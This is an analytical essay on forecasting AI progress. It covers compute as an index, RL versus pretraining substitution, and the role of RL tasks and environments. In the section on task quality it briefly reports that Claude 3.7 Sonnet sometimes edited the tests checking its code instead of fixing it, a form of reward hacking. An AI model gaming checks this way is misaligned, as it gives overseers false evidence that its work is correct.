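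The assumption that reusing data does not help is too strict, and developers can also use existing models to write new training text. Epoch AI, in an essay with writers from Google DeepMind, gives the example of Microsoft's phi-4, for which generating such text took about a quarter of the pretraining compute budget. To the extent that generated text is as good as the original, developers can use compute to produce more data, and the index works again. So the practical question about any input is whether developers can get more of it by spending more money, at the same quality and in time for the next training run.

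If the inputs can't all be collapsed into one index, a forecaster could still use one number for pretraining and a second for the scarce input. This requires separability, meaning that the scarce input does not change the trade-offs among the pretraining inputs.

### A mix that is off the best path

Gopher and Chinchilla are a good test of compute as an index because they used about the same amount. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, or about one token per parameter. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. It beat Gopher on a large range of tasks, with a margin of more than seven percentage points on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. By the corrected coefficients, a balanced model could have matched Gopher's loss with half the compute.

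Smaller mistakes waste much less compute, because the loss changes slowly near the best mix. Czech and colleagues measure "deadweight compute loss", the extra compute a run uses compared with a best-mix run that reaches the same loss. They show that a common way of fitting scaling laws, applied to Llama 3 data, overestimates the best number of tokens by about 60%. For a training run the size of the largest Llama 3 model's, this would waste 6.5% of the compute, or $1.4 million. In simulations with the two multimodal models, the waste was 8% and 10%. Errors of that size are minor in a forecast where compute grows severalfold every year.

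Developers also deliberately depart from the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimizing loss on a fixed training budget. A company that expects many users will often train a smaller model on far more data, because a small model is cheaper to run. The index still works if α = β and every developer uses the same ratio, whatever it is, because the reducible loss still falls as T^(−α/2). The index becomes misleading when the ratio changes over time or differs between the models being compared.

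A new training method can change the best path itself. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was probably its earlier model GPT-4o with extra RL for reasoning. Epoch AI estimates that this training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Yet scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. Part of the gain came from having o1 generate longer reasoning before it answered. Epoch AI argues that using the same compute for more pretraining would hardly have changed the scores.

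If OpenAI had been at the best mix, the last operation spent on RL would have added about as much as the last one spent on pretraining. So the old mix was far from the best, although nobody could have chosen the new one before the method existed. Adding up operations misses such a jump. In a takeoff model, the jump would appear as a sudden rise in algorithmic efficiency (A), which works if the rise is about the same for every capability.

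### Capabilities that weigh inputs differently

A single index of training inputs often isn't valid for every capability. Even if each benchmark has an index that works perfectly, the index may differ between benchmarks. One index works for all capabilities only if they all depend on the inputs through the same combination, so that any two developers who tie on one benchmark tie on all the others.

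Fisher studied when different firms' capital goods can be combined into one total. Under constant returns, with labor free to move between firms, he found that this works only if each firm's equipment is equivalent in every respect to some multiple of another's. Brown illustrates how strict this is with a classroom, where the sound system would have to count as, say, three times the desks. Effective compute, which multiplies compute by algorithmic efficiency, relies on a similar equivalence. It converts better algorithms into extra operations at a single rate for every task and, in most models, at every scale.

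An early attempt at such a conversion shows that the exchange rates can differ widely. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) collected published results on improvements made after pretraining, such as teaching a model to use a web browser or asking it to reason step by step. They estimated a compute-equivalent gain for each improvement. To do this, they estimated how much training compute a model without the improvement would need to match the improved model's benchmark score, then divided that by the training compute the improved model had used. A gain of 5 means that the improvement raised the score as much as using five times the training compute would have.

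Most of the gains were above 5, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. But the gain from the same improvement could vary widely between benchmarks.

| Improvement | Where the gain was large | Where it was smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Training on human demonstrations and preferences (InstructGPT) | More than 3,900 on following instructions | None on many language benchmarks |
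| Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific text | More than 67 on mathematics | About 5 on science and engineering |
| The same, plus a majority vote over many answers | More than 2,000 on mathematics | More than 6 on science and engineering |
| Looking up similar text while predicting | More than 43 on one text-prediction dataset | Lower on others |

Many of these figures are lower bounds, because Davidson and colleagues had to use other people's experiments and often lacked a plain model large enough to match the improved one. They have little confidence in any single figure. They also warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark does not make an improvement as useful overall as five times the compute, since more pretraining tends to help with everything.

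No single exchange rate could correctly convert InstructGPT's training into compute. Counting it as a 3,900-fold increase in compute would predict huge gains on benchmarks where there were none, and counting it as nothing would miss the main reason people found the model useful. An exchange rate based on the Epoch Capabilities Index would depend on which benchmarks the index includes. This matters for takeoff models because their automation schedules cover tasks as different as coding and legal work, and a method equivalent to a large increase in compute on one may add little on the other.

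### Why a good fit to history proves little

The track record of effective compute cannot settle whether the index is valid if the missing inputs grew in step with compute. To see why, suppose that the amount of another input X has always been some function of T, such as X = c·T^g. Capability then depends on T alone in the historical record, because

F(T, X) = F(T, c·T^g).

This is true for any function F and any value of σ. In a curve fitted to compute, the combined effect of both inputs will appear as the effect of compute alone.

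The table shows this for the equal-weight CES function. Compute and a second input, such as RL tasks, both grow tenfold a year for two years. In the third year, compute grows tenfold again, but the supply of tasks stays constant.

| Year | Compute | Tasks | Output, perfect substitutes | Output, σ = 1 | Output, σ = 0.5 | Output, fixed proportions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
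| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 100 | 550 | 316 | 182 | 100 |

All four functions fit perfectly up to year 2, so no statistical method could have picked the right column from the first three rows. The rule that output equals compute fits those rows perfectly too, but it predicts 1,000 for year 3, which is too high in every column.

In economics too, a single index can fit the data well without being valid. Felipe and Fisher (2003), in *Aggregation in Production Functions*, call the problems of aggregation "insurmountable", yet production functions with a single capital index often fit national data well. To find out why, Fisher and colleagues simulated economies in which no valid index existed. Brown reports that a Cobb-Douglas function still predicted wages well whenever labor's share of income stayed roughly constant. The experiments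 also showed that changes in the mix of firms could badly distort estimates of σ, which AI forecasters need.

*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025), which studies AI research rather than model training, has a similar weakness. It relates papers, patents and benchmark progress to computing power and the number of researchers, using a Cobb-Douglas function. The exponents come from payroll shares instead of being fitted, which makes the result more impressive than an ordinary curve fit. The function explains between 66% and 93% of the variation, depending on the measure of output. But the paper assumes that AI's share of all computing stayed constant, which Douglas and Verstyuk themselves doubt. NVIDIA's revenue, for example, rose from 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. When every series trends upward, a function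 can fit well even with a badly measured input. They also caution that a few decades of annual data is a small sample.

Evidence from language models before Chinchilla had a related gap, because the amount of training data had barely varied. GPT-3, Jurassic-1 and Gopher ranged from 175 to 280 billion parameters, and all three trained on about 300 billion tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and used slightly less data. Anyone comparing only these models would have seen that larger ones did better but learned almost nothing about the value of data. In an influential 2020 study, Jared Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers with ten times the compute to make their models 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues varied size and data separately and concluded instead that both should grow by about the same factor.

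## Can reinforcement-learning compute replace pretraining compute?

Until 2026, few researchers had varied pretraining compute and RL compute separately, as Hoffmann and colleagues did with model size and data. Developers can easily move chips between pretraining and RL, but it is less clear how well extra RL makes up for reduced pretraining.

### Broad knowledge and graded practice

A model gets a correction for every token it predicts in pretraining, but in RL it may write thousands of tokens before getting a single grade. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* describes a reasoning model that the company trained from scratch. According to the report, pretraining and midtraining gave the model broad knowledge and skill at prediction, but did not teach it how to behave, how to solve long tasks or how much to think before answering. It learned those things during RL, with no earlier training on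 examples of step-by-step reasoning.

In some games, RL can replace pretraining entirely. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo started by imitating human players, but its successor AlphaZero skipped this step and became stronger through self-play alone. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* why this is not yet practical for language models. The number of possible responses is enormous, and an untrained model almost never produces one that earns a reward, so RL has almost nothing to reinforce. Some pretraining is therefore necessary, and the useful question is how much of the rest RL can replace.

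### The ScaleRL study

The first large public study of how RL gains grow with compute took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on math problems that software can check. They measured its pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed, on 1,000 problems kept out of training. The pass rate followed an S-shaped curve:

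R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (X_mid/X)^B).

R₀ is the pass rate before RL, and X is RL compute. R_max is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. X_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. In the longest run, B was about 1.7. At that value, a model needs about 13 times the compute to go from 10% to 90% of its total gain.

That run lasted 100,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half, leaving out the first 1,500 hours, and got a ceiling of 0.645. The run leveled off near 0.65. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, did much worse on the same data, giving a ceiling of 1.0, which would mean the model eventually solved every problem. Three repeats of a shorter run suggest that the error in an estimated ceiling is about 0.02.

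Khatri and colleagues' training method, ScaleRL, combines existing techniques that they tested one by one. Some techniques only helped the model approach its performance ceiling sooner, but others changed the ceiling. In one setup, using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model write longer answers also raised it, but slowed early progress.

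A larger base model had the same effect. Llama 4 Scout, which uses 17 billion parameters at a time out of a much larger total, outperformed the smaller model while using a sixth of the RL compute. This result is the most direct evidence on substitution, but it comes from a single pair of models that differ in architecture as well as size.

### What a ceiling implies about substitution

Suppose two base models both start at a score of zero, and RL improves them along S-curves with the same midpoint and a slope of 1. The weaker model has a ceiling of 60. The stronger one had ten times as much pretraining and has a ceiling of 75. The table shows how much RL compute each needs to reach a given score, in multiples of the midpoint. All the numbers are invented.

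| Target score | RL compute, weaker base | RL compute, stronger base | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 1.3 |
| 30 | 1 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| 45 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 54 | 9 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| 59 | 59 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 65 | Impossible | 6.5 | None |

A model with a tenth of the pretraining compute needs a third more RL compute to reach a score of 15, and 16 times as much to reach 59. No amount of RL compute is enough for it to reach 60 or higher.

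The elasticity of substitution (σ) follows the same pattern. Suppose the ceiling grows as a power a of pretraining compute P, so that R = k·P^a / (1 + (X_mid/X)^B). Then

σ = 1 / (1 + a·B·s / (a + B·(1 − s))),

where s is the fraction of the ceiling that the model has reached. Far below the ceiling, s is near 0 and σ is near 1, the Cobb-Douglas case. At the ceiling, σ falls to 1/(1 + B). With the table's numbers, σ is 0.92 at half the ceiling, 0.69 at 90% of it and 0.5 at the ceiling itself. With ScaleRL's slope of 1.7, the last figure would be 0.37. The same two inputs can therefore look like fair substitutes in a short RL run and poor ones in a long run.

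The S-shape alone is weak evidence of such a limit, because a pass rate cannot exceed 100%. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* by using Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players and have no maximum. They trained agents from scratch in two simple video games. Ratings rose by 220 to 240 points for every tenfold increase in compute, and the trend correctly predicted the results of much larger runs. Under the usual Elo formula, a rating that rises steadily with the logarithm of compute implies an S-shaped win rate against a fixed opponent, with a ceiling of 100%. The ScaleRL curve flattened at 65%, which suggests a real limit.

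### Ord's case that RL scales poorly

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that RL compute adds far less capability than the same amount of pretraining compute. He starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, as described in Epoch AI's reply to him, *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026). In one chart, letting the model think for 100 times as long raised its score on AIME, a math competition, from about 20% to 80%. In the other, using 100 times as much RL compute raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. On a logarithmic scale, the RL line is half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% through RL would take 10,000 times the compute.

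Ord compares RL with pretraining using earlier estimates that a hundredfold increase in training compute is worth about a thousandfold increase in thinking. Combining the two ratios, RL compute would have to increase a millionfold to match a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute.

Scaling up RL was still worthwhile at first because it used so little compute to begin with. If RL compute grows from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute, total training compute rises by only 9%. But once RL compute equals pretraining compute, another tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies the total by 5.5.

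Ord also argues that most of the benefit of RL comes from longer reasoning, which RL teaches a model to use well. In one early example, the chain of thought became about 30 times longer. The developer pays for RL training once, but the extra tokens add to the cost of every use.

Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* offers a possible reason for the poor returns. A pass-or-fail task that takes a million tokens gives the model less than one bit of information. On such tasks, RL may provide about a millionth as much information per operation as pretraining. This could explain why RL needs more compute, but not why its line is less steep, because needing a constant multiple of the compute only shifts a curve sideways on a logarithmic scale. The line would be less steep if that multiple grew during training, for example because the model's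 attempts kept getting longer.

Even if Ord's exchange rate is right, it describes output elasticities and isn't evidence against σ = 1. Suppose a tenfold increase in pretraining always adds three times as many points as a tenfold increase in RL. Then the two combine as P^0.75 · X^0.25, which is Cobb-Douglas. A developer would do best to use a quarter of its training compute for RL, whatever the total. RL could substitute for pretraining without limit, but making up for a tenfold cut in pretraining would take a thousand times as much RL.

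### Replies to Ord

Epoch AI accepts part of the argument. If a model can already solve a task by thinking for longer, doing so often seems more efficient than adding RL. But RL also lets models solve tasks they previously couldn't, however long they thought, including many of METR's tasks. Epoch AI agrees with Ord that these new abilities also depend largely on longer outputs, partly because harder tasks take more steps.

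The extra cost of long outputs may not last, however. Developers can use a strong model's reasoning to train a smaller, cheaper one, a technique called distillation. They can also train models to reason more briefly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens for the same score, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a given capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. It cautions that heavily distilled models are more brittle and tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks.

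According to *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), companies keep the records of earlier RL runs and use them in later training, including midtraining. The RL compute used on one model therefore also produces training data for the next. Over several generations of models, RL compute could replace more pretraining compute than a single run would suggest.

The 10,000-fold figure is also uncertain. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis, the charts have few points, and the slope depends on the training method. Epoch AI notes that the best method in ScaleRL's comparison had more than twice the slope of GRPO, a widely used alternative. In the longest ScaleRL run, the model went from 20% to 80% of its total gain with about five times the compute. Comparing this run with o1 is not fair, because ScaleRL's test problems came from the same collection as its training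 problems and the gain stopped at a lower ceiling. But the difference is so large that a slope read off one chart should carry little weight.

### Experiments that vary both

Shen and colleagues varied pretraining and RL compute together, using chess to limit the compute needed. They pretrained small models on records of human games, fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then ran RL on puzzles with a single correct solution. They tested 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, with models of 20 million to 680 million parameters.

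Most of the RL runs stopped well before the scores leveled off, so Shen and colleagues fitted a straight line in the logarithm of RL compute:

R = f(L) + g(N, D) · log₁₀(X/X_ref).

L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of pretraining tokens, and X_ref is a fixed reference amount of RL compute. Models with lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of RL. Models trained on more tokens also improved faster during RL. Larger models did too, but the effect was weaker.

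Faster improvement does not prove that σ is below 1, because more of one input also raises the return to the other in a Cobb-Douglas function, where σ equals 1. The smallest models, the only ones whose RL runs came close to leveling off, provide better evidence. Their estimated ceilings ranged from 0.12 to 0.47, and pretraining loss accounted for 90% of the variation. In the theoretical model from *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), more pretraining data likewise lowers the error rate at which RL levels off.

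The best split also shifted toward RL as budgets grew. Under the fitted law, RL's best share of compute is about 20% at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model is best, and 28% at the budget where a 680-million-parameter model is best. These percentages are rough because many other splits do almost as well, but the upward trend remains when Shen and colleagues account for this.

The trade-off depends on whether success is measured over one attempt or several. RL steadily raised the chance that a single attempt would solve a puzzle. When the larger models got 16 attempts, RL hardly helped and sometimes did slight harm, and more pretraining was often the better use of compute. On hard puzzles, RL brought out some correct moves that the model had almost never considered, but it also reinforced wrong ones.

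To see whether the results extended beyond chess, Shen and colleagues trained a billion-parameter language model on up to 200 billion tokens, mostly math. Longer pretraining again led to faster improvement during RL and higher scores afterward.

The content of pretraining matters as well as the amount. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compares two ways to strengthen a billion-parameter model trained on 50 billion tokens. Adding 10 billion math-heavy tokens, which takes about 20% more compute, greatly increased what the model later gained from RL on math. Making the model four times larger takes about four times the compute, and it raised the score before RL but did little to increase the gain from RL. This qualifies ScaleRL's finding about model size and means that pretraining compute is an imperfect measure of how much a base model can gain from RL.

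### How developers split their compute

In June 2025, the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis still described spending on RL as generally small compared with pretraining. But that spending was growing quickly. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase in RL compute between OpenAI's o1 and o3, and a similar jump between xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article by the digital agency Digital Applied, reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, disclosed using more compute for RL on its Composer 1.5 model than for pretraining the base model.

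| Model | RL or post-training compute as a share of pretraining compute | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | Under 10% | Epoch AI's estimate |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 3.75% | Figure given by Khatri and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, at launch | Probably under 5% | Estimate by Kourabi and Patel |
| Qwen models, January 2026 | About 5% | Estimate by Kourabi and Patel |
| Grok 4 | About 100% | Ord's reading of xAI's launch chart |
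| Composer 1.5 | Over 100% | Cursor, as reported by Digital Applied |

These figures are only roughly comparable because those for Gemini and Qwen include all post-training. None of the models in the table is at the frontier in December 2026. The table also excludes compute used for experiments, and Epoch AI finds that final training runs make up only a small share of research and development compute at OpenAI and the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax.

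The growing share of compute used for RL is weak evidence about σ, because the relative price of the two kinds of compute has hardly changed. The share more likely grew because companies were learning to use a new method and started far from the best mix.

The best evidence from frontier models that RL can substitute for pretraining comes from OpenAI. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and relied on post-training for 18 months of gains. It kept up with Google, Anthropic and xAI, even though they got significant gains from larger pretraining runs. At least over that range, extra RL made up for a good deal of missing pretraining, with help from longer reasoning.

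### Which production functions fit

The evidence suggests that RL compute can partly replace pretraining compute. RL gains level off at a height that depends on the base model, which is inconsistent with perfect substitution. But the two inputs don't seem to be needed in fixed proportions, since Shen and colleagues found that many splits of compute between them did about equally well, and a larger model in the ScaleRL study needed much less RL.

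Cobb-Douglas is a reasonable approximation in the middle of the S-curve, where scores rise roughly with the logarithm of compute. Microsoft AI reports gains of this kind over thousands of RL steps. The exponent on RL should probably be smaller than the one on pretraining. Ord's exchange rate implies that a quarter of the compute should go to RL, which is within Shen and colleagues' range of 20% to 28%. Ord's inputs are rough, so the agreement may well be a coincidence.

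A CES function with a constant σ below 1 produces a ceiling, but it also implies that the best split between the two kinds of compute is the same at every budget when they cost the same. Shen and colleagues found instead that the best split shifts toward RL. An S-curve whose ceiling rises with pretraining seems most defensible. It lets σ fall from about 1 to well below 1 as RL approaches the ceiling. Nobody has measured how fast the ceiling rises at frontier scale.

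This uncertainty has a limited effect on many forecasts, because they can treat total training compute as a single input as long as developers divide it well between pretraining and RL. Substitution becomes important when something other than money limits one of them, for instance if developers run out of new text for pretraining. RL could then sustain progress for a while, but its returns would shrink as models approached their ceilings.

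Results on small and open models may not carry over to frontier runs. Shen and colleagues left out each model size in turn and predicted its results from the other sizes. The error was about three times as large for the largest models as for any other size, and those models had less than a thousandth as many parameters as Microsoft AI's. Zheng and colleagues argue against expecting scaling laws in every RL environment, because in one of their two games the best model size did not rise steadily with compute.

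Khatri and colleagues also kept the training problems fixed and added compute by repeating them, while a frontier developer can keep adding new ones. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues found that the benefit of more attempts per problem levels off sooner when there are fewer problems, because the model overfits to the easy ones. So part of the ceiling ScaleRL measured may come from its fixed set of problems rather than the base model.

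## Do training tasks and environments limit what compute can buy?

If a fixed set of problems causes part of the ceiling in RL, adding problems should raise that ceiling. How much it rises depends on how the new problems differ from the old ones. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, adding new kinds of problems helped considerably more than adding problems of the same kind, which helped little.

### What makes a task useful

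An RL environment, such as a cloned spreadsheet program, gives the model a state to act on, and each task adds a prompt and a grader. Barber and Denain note that one copy of an office program can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often has only one task. Counts of environments from different sources are therefore hard to compare.

A task teaches the model nothing when every attempt gets the same pass-or-fail score. If the model succeeds with probability p on each of n attempts, the chance of this is

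pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model attempts a task 64 times, the chance that every attempt fails is 27% for a task it solves 2% of the time, and 94% for one it solves 0.1% of the time. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted tasks with a pass rate of at least 2–3%. A developer might also discard a task once the pass rate reaches about 70%. As the model improves, the developer therefore has to keep replacing tasks with harder ones.

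Bad grading can do more harm than no grading. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) describes how Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes edited the tests that checked its code instead of fixing the code. A model may also find the answer in later versions of a program if the task's builder forgot to hide them. If the grader rewards such tricks, more compute makes them more common. Weak models may be affected most, since *EnvScaler* (2026), which covers automatically generated environments for tool use, reports that noisy rewards mislead small models more easily.

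### The Mechanize calculation

In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) consider how much a developer should pay for a good task, starting from what it costs to train on one. They write for Mechanize, a company that builds RL environments.

In their experience, an attempt at a frontier task took about 100,000 tokens in August 2025. They assumed 500,000 tokens a year later, because Epoch AI had observed that attempts were getting five times longer each year. They priced the tokens at $15 per million, what xAI then charged for Grok 4 output, because a company that uses its chips for training can't use them to serve customers. At that price, one attempt costs $7.50. With 64 attempts per task, as in the training of DeepSeek-R1, using a task once costs $480. Using it five times across research and production runs costs $2,400.

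Erdil and colleagues argue that data and compute are complements, so a developer who spends $2,400 on compute for a task would be foolish to spend only $100 on the task itself. They predicted that within about a year AI companies would pay a few thousand dollars per task, and that they would move away from tasks generated automatically or made by low-paid contractors.

This conclusion suits Mechanize, whose post ends by inviting readers to apply for jobs building sophisticated environments. The arithmetic is correct, but it gives only the cost of compute. Putting a price on the task also requires knowing how much task quality matters and how easily compute can replace it.

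### How the best price depends on substitution

Suppose the value of training on a task is an equal-weight CES function of the money spent making the task and the tokens used on it. With suitable units, it is best to spend equally on both at $15 per million tokens, which means $2,400 on the task. This assumption is generous to Mechanize. If the tokens per task stay the same but their price falls to a fraction f of what it was, the best task price becomes $2,400 · f^σ.

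The table shows how much a developer loses by pairing a $100 task with $2,400 of compute, and how the best task price changes if tokens cost a third as much.

| Elasticity of substitution | Value with a $100 task, relative to the best split of the same $2,500 | Best task price at $5 per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | $2,400 |
| 0.5 | 15% | $1,390 |
| 1 | 39% | $800 |
| 2 | 70% | $270 |

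The warning about waste holds up well if σ is 1 or lower. At σ = 2, the cheap task still loses 30% of the value, but a developer loses much less by misjudging the best price. Cheaper tokens lower the best task price unless σ is zero, and they lower it more when σ is high because the developer can then substitute them for quality.

If the model learns as much from later uses of a task as from the first, the best task price at a given token price is proportional to the number of uses, whatever σ is. It would be $480 for a task used once and $4,800 for a task used ten times.

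The complementarity argument may show how a developer should divide its total budget between tasks and compute, but it leaves open whether to buy a few elaborate tasks or many simple ones. A developer with expensive compute could buy one task for $2,400 and use it five times, or buy five different tasks for $480 each and use each one once. Both plans spend the same amounts on tasks and on compute. The better choice depends on whether the model gains more from quality or from variety.

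Mechanize's staff have since put more weight on variety. In Niederman, Yang and Erdil's *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code*, a company discussion, Erdil says a typical RL run uses each task "maybe a couple of times", because too much repetition hurts generalization. Each task therefore uses fairly little compute. Stephen Yang, a Mechanize engineer, adds that AI companies want cheaper environments in very large quantities. Both say it makes more sense to pay for quality in evaluation tasks, which researchers run repeatedly.

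Market prices are somewhat below the 2025 prediction. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly reported $200 to $2,000 per task, with $20,000 possible but rare.

### Would better environments cause a jump?

If σ is low and environments have been poor, much of the compute used for RL so far was wasted, and good environments could produce a sudden gain. *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues against expecting such a jump. It agrees that environments will improve and that this will matter a great deal, but argues that better environments probably also drove a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025, so the existing trend already includes their effect. On this view, steady trends in AI come from many advances that each look like a breakthrough to the people working on them, and progress would slow without the next one.

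Companies could also start putting much more effort into environments, but according to the post, they would have to take it from other work that was probably almost as useful. This would cause a jump only if environments were both neglected and a much better investment than the alternatives, and the author saw little public evidence for that.

The author estimates that compute costs $10 to $1,000 per task, based on 100 to 1,000 attempts at $0.10 to $1 each, which is lower than Mechanize's estimate. When a reader pointed out Mechanize's calculation, the author replied that companies also train on many smaller tasks and that customer prices may be three times the cost of the compute. The author expected spending on environments to be about a tenth of spending on RL compute, because companies already know how to buy chips at scale but cannot expand production of good environments as quickly.

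That last point partly supports the other side. If companies want more good environments than they can buy, they are not at the best mix of inputs, and an easier way of making environments could have a large effect. One commenter similarly doubted that companies have already accounted for everything when they are short of people and of the ability to test ideas. According to the post, AI systems may learn to build the environments themselves, but the effect will probably grow gradually, since AI that can help people make mediocre environments will come before AI that can make good ones alone.

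The two sides disagree less about substitution than it seems. Tasks and compute can be strong complements without any jump if developers have been increasing both together, because a jump requires one of them to have fallen behind. Anthropic's acceleration in 2026 shows that trends can break, but it doesn't settle this dispute, because some of AI's help with research may have gone into building environments.

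### More problems or more kinds of problems?

*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026), a position paper, distinguishes three things a developer can increase: the number of attempts, the number of tasks under the same rules, and the number of environments with different rules. Experiments suggest that this distinction matters.

Adding tasks of the same kind often helps little. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on either 25,000 or 81,000 real coding problems. Performance leveled off early with both sets, and the larger set brought no proportional gain.

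Models can also repeat training tasks many times with little harm. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) kept the total amount of training on math problems fixed while reducing the number of distinct problems. Using each problem 25 times did not significantly reduce performance on new math problems, but at 100 times the model began to overfit. Cheng and colleagues found that with 6,000 problems, increasing the number of attempts per problem helped up to 512. With 500 problems, a twelfth as many, the benefit stopped at 256 attempts per problem, and using 512 made results worse.

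These results are evidence against the idea that compute and the number of tasks must grow in fixed proportions. But the test problems resembled the training problems, so the results provide little evidence about performance on other work.

In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of variety directly. They wrote 400 small environments, including sorting, Sudoku and integration, each able to generate unlimited problems and check the answers. They then trained four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of these environments with otherwise identical settings, and tested them on 2,500 problems from 50 environments kept out of training. Every increase in the number of environments improved the results. A shortage of problems cannot explain the difference, because even a single environment never runs out of them.

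In a second experiment, Zeng and colleagues took a model with 1.5 billion parameters that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU-hours of RL on about 136,000 problems. Another 3,600 GPU-hours on the same problems raised its average score on six reasoning benchmarks by 0.49 points. Training on the 400 new environments instead raised it by 3.37 points in about 1,100 GPU-hours, or roughly 22 times as much per GPU-hour. This is the clearest case of tasks limiting the gains from compute. However, the new training also adjusted the difficulty as the model improved, so the variety of environments may not explain the whole gain.

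Sancaktar and colleagues also held the number of problems fixed. They compared training on 20,000 problems from one environment, in which the model writes a program from examples, with training on 5,000 from each of four environments, including that one. In the other three, the model predicts a program's output, finds an input that gives a certain output, or finds an input that makes a test fail. The mixture led to better results on math, which was not part of the training. On coding, the mixture led to slightly worse results when the model had one attempt per problem but better results when it had ten.

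Adding 20,000 synthetic problems to the 25,000 real ones, without increasing the amount of training, improved coding results for all three models tested. On most coding measures, models trained on the combined set also did better than those trained on the 81,000 real problems.

### Difficulty and quality

Problems of medium difficulty seem to work best for training. When Sancaktar and colleagues trained models on 3,036 easy, medium or hard problems, the easy set gave quick early gains but led to overfitting, and the hard set gave too few successes for the models to learn quickly. The medium set gave the best overall balance. Cheng and colleagues found that adding very easy problems to a mixture didn't help and could reduce performance on the others. On hard sets, they got better results with fewer attempts per problem, because extra attempts used up compute on problems the model kept failing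 to solve.

The right task difficulty changes during training. Zeng and colleagues gave a model sorting problems from a fixed, easy range, and learning stopped once it had mastered them. A very wide range kept some useful problems available, but most were too easy or too hard. They got better results by raising the difficulty one level whenever the model solved 90% of the hardest current problems. A developer who can adjust tasks this way can use far more compute before having to build a new environment.

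None of these experiments compares cheap tasks with expensive ones, so they don't test Mechanize's claim about price. Zeng and colleagues' results weaken its case against automatically generated tasks, since their generated tasks worked well even in very large numbers. But people had carefully written all the generators. Zeng and colleagues also tried having 2025 frontier models write them, but struggled to maintain quality without human help. Their experience suggests spending heavily on each environment and very little on each task.

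### Transfer to other work

The number of environments a developer needs depends on how much training in one environment carries over to other work. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained models in one environment at a time and tested them in five. The table shows the score changes for the larger model, which had 7 billion parameters.

| Training environment | Change in the same environment | Average change in the other four |
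|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| Answering questions with a search engine | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| Crafting items in a game | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| Household tasks | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| Moving through a grid world | +21.8 | −3.2 |

On average, the model gained 41 points in the environment where it trained and 3.4 points in other environments. Transfer between environments varied widely. The shopping score, initially 29, rose to 47 after training on search questions but fell to 10 after training in the grid world. Transfer from easy to hard tasks within an environment was much stronger. Training only on easy shopping tasks raised the model's score on hard ones by 60 points.

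In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) found in preliminary runs that scores in environments the model had not trained on fell as training continued. Training transferred best from environments that required the model to process more information and plan further ahead, whether or not they were realistic. Sokoban, a simple puzzle about pushing boxes, prepared a model better for simulated laboratory work than a more realistic household environment did. Adding irrelevant details to what the model saw also improved transfer, which suggests that developers can make existing environments more useful with little effort.

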